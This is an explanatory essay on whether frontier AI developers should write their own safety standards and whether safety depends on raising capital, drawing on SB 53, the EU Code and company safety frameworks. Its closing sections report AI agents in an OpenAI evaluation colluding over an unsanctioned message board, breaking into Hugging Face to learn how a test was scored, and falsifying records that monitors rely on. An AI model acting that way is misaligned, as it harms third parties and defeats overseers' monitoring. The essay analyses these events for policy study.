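# Should the developers of frontier AI set its safety standards, and does safety depend on raising capital?

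## What is being claimed about developers, safety standards and capital

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In December 2026 there are only a handful, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They sell access to their models, and they also decide much of what counts as building a model safely: which dangers to test for, how bad a result has to be before they hold a model back, and how much of this the public can read. The European Union and several American states now have laws on the subject, but under these laws the companies still draft many of the rules that apply to them.

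Two arguments favor a large role for frontier AI developers. The first is that they should set the safety standards for AI because they know the systems best and other companies follow their lead. The second is that a company that cares about safety has to raise a great deal of capital, because safety research needs the most capable models and those models are enormously expensive. People often make the two arguments together and so merge three questions that can have different answers: who shapes safety practice, who should shape it, and who pays for the work.

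### Norms, standards and laws

A rule against developers releasing a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon can exist as a norm, a standard or a law.

A safety norm is a practice that people in the field expect developers to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose every large developer asks biologists to question a new model before release, and delays the release if its answers reveal too much. Journalists and the company's own staff would criticize a company that skipped this step. But an outsider would have no standard for judging whether a company had done it properly.

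A safety standard is a written requirement against which someone can check a developer's conduct or its model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains one. According to a summary by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, a company must always assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If the company finds the risk too high, it must add safeguards and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable. Companies choose whether to sign the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as a company that has not signed.

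The law applies to Meta anyway. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address weapons risks, and since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to fine those that fail to, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission lets providers that sign the Code rely on its safety chapter to comply with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign must show compliance some other way.

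Voluntary safety practices can become law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, describes how developers try out practices, which are then written into standards, on which governments eventually base legal requirements. California followed this route in 2025 with a law called SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy (*California SB 53*, 2025). The legislature noted that the major developers already published frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. It found their reporting too uneven to protect the public, and made the practice compulsory for large developers. People who write voluntary norms now may therefore be shaping future law, which is one reason it matters so much who writes them.

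California's legislators also had to decide who counts as a frontier developer. Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier models as those that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, because a developer has to take many precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. They admitted that this definition was too loose for a regulator to use. SB 53 instead uses computing power, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

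### Five powers, and who can hold them

The California law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Legislators left developers to decide how much help is too much. Each developer must define its own thresholds, publish them and follow them.

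Standard-setting consists of five separable powers, and SB 53 distributes them unevenly, so asking who "sets the standard" in California is not very informative.

| Power | What it means for the biological-weapons rule | Who holds it under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Deciding how much help is too much | The developer |
| Testing | Questioning the model and measuring how much help it gives | The developer, which must describe how it uses outside assessors |
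| Certifying | Declaring, in a form others can rely on, that the model or the developer passed | Nobody |
| Enforcing | Penalizing a developer that breaks the rule, or blocking its model | The state Attorney General, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Revising | Moving the line as models and biology change | The developer, which must review its framework at least once a year |

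The bill's approach is "very light-touch", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and the table shows why. The Attorney General can sue a company for failing to follow its own framework, but if the company has written a vague threshold, there is little to enforce. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies with its framework. It can weaken its rules, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

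OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a different division of powers, in which a federal center tests models and certifies outside assessors while developers still decide whether to release their models. Anderljung and colleagues contrast penalties, which come after a developer has broken a rule, with licenses, which a developer must obtain beforehand, much as a drug company must show proper testing before it can sell a drug. The difference is large for a rule about biological weapons, because a fine imposed after an attack comes too late to prevent it, though it might prevent the next one.

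### The argument that developers should set the standards

Stated in steps, the first argument is short:

1. Leading developers influence what other developers do.
2. Leading developers know more than anyone else about the systems.
3. Therefore, leading developers should set the safety standards.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known account of the first premise, which is called the "Race to the Top". It holds that one developer's good practice pushes rivals to match it, through hiring, customers and publicity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He reports that those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. Amodei has an interest in the claim and gives no figures, but the mechanism is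 plausible. California has also turned a company practice into law, which is evidence that developers can influence standards through legislation too.

Developers train the models and watch millions of people use them, which supports the second premise. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users keep finding abilities and failures that the developer missed, sometimes years after release, and the developer is well placed to collect these findings. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that a rulebook prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete.

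For the biological-weapons rule, however, the second premise is true of the model but doubtful when applied to the threat. Judging whether a model's answer is dangerous requires knowledge of both the model and weapons, and OpenAI itself concedes that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological defense that no private company can replicate.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises describe how things are and the conclusion is about how they ought to be. A landlord knows a building's wiring better than the fire inspector does, and other landlords may copy it, but few people would infer that the landlord should sign the fire certificate. Influence can even support the opposite conclusion. If rivals copy the leader's threshold, they also copy its mistakes, which is a reason to have someone else review it.

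To close the gap, supporters need a further premise, something like the claim that standards set by the companies with the most knowledge and influence will protect the public better than standards set by any available alternative. Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Because it is a comparison, critics can't refute it merely by showing that developers have mixed motives; they also have to say who would do better. Supporters have to address motives too, because a company's ability to write good standards is little evidence that it will do so when a strict threshold would delay its own product.

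The case for letting developers set standards also depends on which powers the supporter has in mind. Developers' knowledge of the models is a good reason to have them help write, test and revise the standards, but a much weaker reason to let them certify compliance or enforce it, because the value of those judgments comes largely from the independence of whoever makes them.

Few developers defend the full conclusion. President Trump gave its bluntest recent statement in September 2026, when he said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all called in 2026 for independent testing before release, The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported.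 In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged that self-regulation, in which firms write and enforce the rules that bind them, would probably not be enough. A partial version, in which developers do much of the drafting and outsiders check the results, has more support inside the industry.

### The argument that safety needs capital

Capital formation means raising money from investors, lenders or retained earnings and turning it into productive assets, which for a frontier developer are data centers and trained models. Safety work covers alignment research (trying to make models do what their developers and users intend), dangerous-capability testing, safeguards against misuse, monitoring and security. For example, training a new model is capital formation, while paying biologists to test whether it can help someone make a weapon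 is safety work and costs far less.

The second argument, versions of which both Anthropic and OpenAI have made, runs as follows:

1. Some safety work needs frontier models.
2. Frontier models cost very large sums.
3. Therefore, a safety-minded developer must raise very large sums.
4. The position it gains by doing so also buys influence over safety norms.

The technical case for the first step is decent. Anderljung and colleagues report that models' overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power, while particular abilities can appear rather suddenly, though other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. If the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen appears only in the largest model, tests on a smaller one will miss it. Other safety work, such as securing a data center or drafting a procedure for reporting incidents, doesn't require a frontier model.

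Few people dispute the second step, although the figures go out of date quickly. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and people who make the argument now cite billions.

The third step goes further than the first two support. They imply that somebody has to pay for frontier models and that safety researchers have to be able to work on them, but the funders and the researchers needn't be the same people. Government scientists in the United States test models that they did not pay to train, under agreements described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Public money could also pay for computing. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a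 state-backed computing cluster, though only if the legislature funds it, and nothing in the statute suggests a cluster big enough to train a frontier model.

A defender of the third step must also argue either that outsiders' access will never be good enough, or that careless companies will build frontier models regardless and it is better to have a careful company among them. Both beliefs are reasonable, but neither is a fact about the price of computing. The second also depends heavily on the careful company staying careful while it competes.

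Amodei accepts that the fourth step has a drawback. The Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. If that's right, the same investment that gives a company influence over safety norms also shortens the time in which anyone can use that influence.

### How the two arguments join

The argument about capital leads into the argument about standards. Capital pays for a frontier model, and training and selling the model gives a company knowledge and influence. Supporters cite that knowledge and influence as the reasons developers should set the standards. Anyone who accepts every step ends up believing that the companies best at raising money should have the most say over safety rules, a view few people would endorse if it were stated that plainly.

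The claim that developers should set safety standards and the claim that safety depends on raising capital can be accepted separately. You can think that a safety-minded company should raise billions and then obey rules that somebody else writes and enforces. Amodei's position in November 2026 was close to this, since he defended Anthropic's influence and proposed legislation to bind it in the same essay. You can also think that developers should write the standards because they understand the models, without believing that they raised the money for safety's sake. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. However, a company that both raises capital and sets its own standards has a conflict of interest. It owes a return to investors who want the model on sale, and it also decides how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

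### Who holds the five powers in December 2026

Developers write most of the safety standards. California requires large developers to draft their own frameworks, signatories to the EU Code do the same under its first commitment, and the six companies in the voluntary White House Accord have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Developers test their own models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests some of them before release under voluntary agreements, the oldest of which, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes. Nobody has a general power to certify a frontier model as safe. Where standards are enforced, governments enforce them. California's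 Attorney General can seek penalties, and the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market or fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The US has no comparable federal statute, although The Next Web reported that the federal government intervened twice in 2026 to restrict or delay frontier models over fears about cyberattacks. Whoever wrote a standard usually revises it, so developers amend their own frameworks and legislatures amend the laws around them.

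## How leading developers influence safety practice across the industry

The argument for letting developers set safety standards starts from the factual premise that leading developers influence what others do. The best evidence is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had published their own, and the European Union and California had written the idea into their rules. But developers have also loosened their promises because of what rivals did or might do, and part of the original idea came from outside the companies.

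### Four ways a practice spreads

The simplest way leading developers influence safety practice is by having rivals copy their safety frameworks. Staff at one company can read another's framework, borrow its structure and set their own thresholds with little effort. Journalists and officials can then ask a third company why it has no framework. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that it had hoped from the start that other companies would adopt similar policies, which would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws.

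Competition for staff influences rivals only if they lose something, as in Amodei's account of recruits who told the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. The AI blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but worries that it may mislead rivals. Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit, so candidates have a reason to praise its safety practices even if those practices didn't affect their decision, and rivals may overestimate the practices' value. The practices would still spread, at least until a rival noticed that it could hire well without them. Customers can exert similar pressure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, mentions a "trust premium" that helps companies known for safety win customers and partners as well as staff.

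Published methods also spread out of self-interest, because they save rivals the work of inventing them. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block content about chemical and biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have since deployed similar ones. A rival that doesn't admire Anthropic may still do this to avoid bad publicity. A company that considers itself the leader can also adopt its rivals' methods. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, though it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

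Legislation applies even to companies that have ignored the other pressures. When several companies already follow a practice, legislators have evidence that requiring it is workable and can borrow some of the wording. A company that already complies has little to lose from such a law and may gain, because its rivals must then bear the same costs. Anthropic backed SB 53 while it was still a bill and called it a solid starting point for national rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

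### From one company's policy to California law

Anthropic's first policy, dated 19 September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, for example enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic defined the nearer sets in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, expecting to fill them in when it knew more.

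OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Both kept the link between capability and safeguards, but the three companies didn't adopt a common scale. Anthropic numbered its levels, OpenAI called its thresholds "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind used the term "Critical Capability Levels". An outsider can't easily tell whether a model that has crossed one company's threshold would also have crossed another's.

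In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. This spread the norm well beyond the three companies that had started it, to firms such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The norm also lost some force, because promising a framework is easier than writing one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares all twelve published policies that METR knew of in December 2025. At least eight of the twenty companies had therefore not published one.

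The EU Code of Practice of 2025 specified more exactly what companies' safety frameworks must contain. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what models can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the company's model has reached, so that the company has to think ahead. The Code kept the if-then logic and still lets each company decide where to set its tiers.

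In 2025, SB 53 gave developers' safety frameworks legal force, but each developer still writes its own. A promise to pause is therefore enforceable only against a developer that chose to include one in its framework.

A company can also respond to such a law by keeping two documents. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that the framework is weaker than the main policy and contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic says it wants to keep the main policy focused on the central dangers and not stretch it to cover every obligation. That is a sensible way to write a policy, but it means that Anthropic wrote a separate document to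 satisfy a law that its main policy helped to inspire.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR read the twelve policies and looked for nine elements in each, quoting the passages it relied on.

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies whose policies lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
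| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six of the twelve companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The most common elements were those that constrain companies least. All twelve had some safeguards, some oversight and a plan for revision, but fewer specified conditions under which they would stop. The least common element was a promise to test models hard enough to reveal their full capabilities. This gap is serious because halfhearted testing will rarely show that a model has crossed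 the company's thresholds.

Companies may also define the same element of a safety policy differently. For biological weapons, Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background. OpenAI considered much the same people but measured the help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared its models with a world without generative AI. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which suggests that a model becomes easier to release once somebody else has released an equally helpful one. Two of these companies could therefore get the same result from the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

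METR compared documents, and a company may not do what it has written. In May 2025, Anthropic both kept a commitment and softened it. It activated its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that a new model had passed the biological threshold. It also revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of such a theft, and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was deciding the scope of a standard that it had to meet itself.

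Checks from outside the company are limited. Anthropic has committed to a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether those procedures worked. The company also sets its own public safety goals and judges its own progress. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic declared one goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programs between April and September. The result may well be sound, but Williams and Freund describe this kind of arrangement as a company grading its own homework.

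### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, the company will maintain its existing safeguards, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and pursue a list of non-binding goals. It moved the more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into the recommendations for the industry.

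Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies are finished. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. The research institute RAND has described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

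Anthropic's main justification, though, was about competitors. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected its least careful rivals to do, which is close to the opposite of the Race to the Top.

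People who follow these policies closely disagree about Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between developers and governments harder, but deserves thanks for saying so in advance. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They point out that a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause, so the promise to pause had always been conditional, and they think openness is better than a commitment nobody intends to keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause.

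Williams and Freund worry about the effect on other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the company that invented the pause commitment now calls it unrealistic, others have an excuse to drop theirs, and they may do so without adopting the new risk reports.

The rewrite also changed the starting point. Previously, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if rivals didn't match it. Now it starts with a lower level and will raise it in certain cases. One is when it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams). Another is when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can show they have contained the catastrophic risks. In either case, it promises to delay its own models if necessary. A single careless competitor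 is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, and if every developer adopted the same terms, each could wait for the others to move first. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but that month's version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed a model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building it, until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research continued. So a developer can slow down without a written commitment, but outsiders can't count on such delays.

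### Clauses that let a developer match a weaker rival

Developers began referring to rivals in their safety policies well before the 2026 rewrite. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen frameworks in October 2025, one more than METR because they included Shanghai AI Lab, and found that at least six referred in some way to competitors' models when assessing risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published versions of the idea in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Some versions are explicit and others are vague. Amazon's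 mentions only "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rival models.

These clauses are based on marginal risk, the amount that a model adds to the risk already in the world. If a rival's model already explains how to make a weapon, refusing to explain it protects few people and costs money. Under its clause, OpenAI will relax safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it will disclose the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

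To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Developers struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, let alone a rival's. Public claims about a model may be exaggerated, and companies keep some safeguards secret. A developer that overestimates a rival's model, or underestimates its safeguards, may remove useful protections.

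Total risk can rise even if the company gets these facts right. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in a million of them, or ten people. If a developer with 200 million users then lowers its safeguards to the same level, the total rises to 210, even though the two models are equally risky per user. The argument for relaxing safeguards is stronger when the threat is a determined attacker, who will use whichever model is least guarded. But attackers can also combine models, and Williams and colleagues warn that two models with slightly different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

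If six companies relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the existing risk by 5%, the total risk rises by about a third (1.05 to the sixth power is 1.34), even though each company could call its own contribution minor. Safeguards could also erode suddenly if one company's defection triggers clauses in several other frameworks that let those companies relax theirs at the same time.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths. An airline's passengers depend on that airline, so the comparison fits harms to a developer's own users much better than it fits biological attacks. The victims of an attack gain nothing from one model's refusal if another model helps the attacker. These clauses also only permit companies to lower their safeguards, and companies can tighten the clauses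 again. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a line saying its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept a narrower provision about security.

### Influence without the lead

Amodei writes in a footnote to a November 2026 essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, just less powerfully. The history of safety frameworks supports this. When Anthropic published the first one, most people in the field regarded OpenAI's GPT-4 as the most capable model, and OpenAI later followed with its own framework.

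Anthropic hasn't always been so relaxed about its position. Calvin's list of complaints includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If the footnote is right and the comment is wrong, the wish to influence rivals is a weaker reason for a safety-minded developer to build the most capable model, particularly since being ahead speeds up the race. However, Amodei's claim is about how much influence a developer has, and nobody has measured how much the lead adds.

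Some of the influence came from organizations that don't sell frontier models. METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it. Anthropic also uses RAND's security levels as the standard for some of its recommendations. These organizations still needed a developer to act on their ideas, because only a company can commit to a pause that a nonprofit proposes. Being a frontier developer may therefore matter more than being the leading one.

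The newer practice of admitting embedded evaluators has spread in much the same way. Amodei proposed this in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other companies. OpenAI then made a similar commitment, and the White House Accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. According to thezvi, though, the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

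Other developers have taken little notice of the leaders. xAI trains frontier models, yet METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's policy. Cohere's framework concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and has no capability thresholds. Practices that require little sacrifice probably spread more easily. A rival can copy a framework with a few months of staff time, but copying a refusal to sell means giving up revenue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended the Race to the Top by pointing to sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Amodei also listed support for export controls, an issue on which thezvi observes that OpenAI has moved the other way.

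### Copying and common causes

Twelve companies have similar frameworks, but the similarity doesn't prove that the rest copied one of them. Several could have taken the idea from METR, which was promoting it, and governments were also asking for frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025 because they had promised in the Seoul commitments to publish by the next summit, which took place in Paris that month.

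Similar wording is slightly better evidence of influence than similar structure. Anthropic's biological threshold refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The texts alone don't show whether one company borrowed from the other or both consulted the same small community of biosecurity experts.

Anthropic states without qualification that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. It has an obvious interest in believing this, but thezvi, who harshly criticizes the 2026 rewrite of the policy, agrees that Anthropic got the two companies to develop frameworks. A critic's agreement is some evidence for the claim, and the order of events is consistent with it. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have published a framework anyway, perhaps a few months later and with METR's help.

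Timing can be misleading evidence of influence in recent cases too. On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a statement, according to UA.News. They may have been responding to Amodei, but they proposed something different, flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and both companies had been through the same year of incidents and political pressure.

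The February 2026 rewrite provides a rough test, because Anthropic weakened one practice and introduced another on the same day. If rivals copy Anthropic, some should since have softened their conditions for halting, and some should have begun to publish risk reports. There is some evidence that the reports have spread. In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, and by the end of the year thezvi was praising risk reports from OpenAI and, on some occasions, Google. But SB 53 and the EU Code call for much of the same information, so the two companies may have been preparing it for regulators anyway.

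## The case for developers writing the standards

Influence alone doesn't entitle leading developers to write safety standards, so supporters give five main reasons why developers would write better ones than anyone else. First, developers know their models and can examine them in ways outsiders can't. Second, they can revise a rule as fast as the models change. Third, they know which safeguards are workable. Fourth, a disaster at one company would hurt the others, so the whole industry has a reason to be careful. Fifth, nobody else is ready to do the job.

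### Knowledge, advice and authority

A developer has a model's training records, the version without safety filters, logs of how its staff use the model, and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Someone without this knowledge can easily write a rule that makes things worse. Kumari gives an example from Anthropic in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A person in distress who asks about suicide may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help, but a model that refuses every such question does well on a test that counts refusals. A legislator who required a high refusal rate would think the rule was strict, even though it could keep people from getting that help.

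Critics reply that outsiders also have relevant knowledge, as OpenAI concedes about biological defense, and that developers cause some of the gaps in it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. AISI could do this work because developers gave it access. If outsiders' knowledge depends on access, one remedy is to give more people access, which doesn't require giving developers more power.

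Even with access, outsiders need time to understand what they find. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has acknowledged a full independent investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. Anyone writing standards without the developers' help would start out understanding much less than the developers do.

That makes developers' advice nearly indispensable, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide. Suppose a developer finds that its model raises a novice's chance of completing one step toward a pathogen from 10% to 15%. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against the model's benefits to honest biologists, and the people who might die have at least as much claim to a say in that as the engineers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the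 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers' expertise should inform federal rules but that government should have the final authority to set them. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted many kinds of participants to help set standards.

Supporters who think developers' expertise should give them authority also need to argue that people without that expertise will misuse their advice. There is some evidence for this. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. Supporters of developer-written standards can fairly blame this on giving authority to people who lack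 the expertise. But the officials were ignoring the government's own experts, so the episode equally supports giving those experts more authority.

### What the Hugging Face break-in showed about competence

The argument from knowledge depends on companies using the safeguards they understand. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that turned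 out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped. It was monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also run the evaluations without the protections that surround the models it sells. When it later tested ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software on the same kind of task, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These figures are OpenAI's own, and METR's investigation didn't cover the company's response or planned fixes.

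People missed warnings as well. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI wiped the message board as a side effect of other repairs. It then resumed testing, and the agents rebuilt the board. The leaders handling those repairs hadn't understood what the other team had seen in May. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later.

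OpenAI had the technical knowledge, since within weeks it could explain which safeguards would have worked. But it had no rule requiring staff to use them on internal tests, and it hadn't made clear who was responsible for stopping a test. An outsider with no secret knowledge could have written a rule requiring staff to monitor every test in which a powerful model has tools. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

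METR's investigation also suggests that outsiders can learn a lot in a short time, though OpenAI largely set the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, which is worrying because monitors depend on such records. But OpenAI chose the period they could study and could redact non-public information. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

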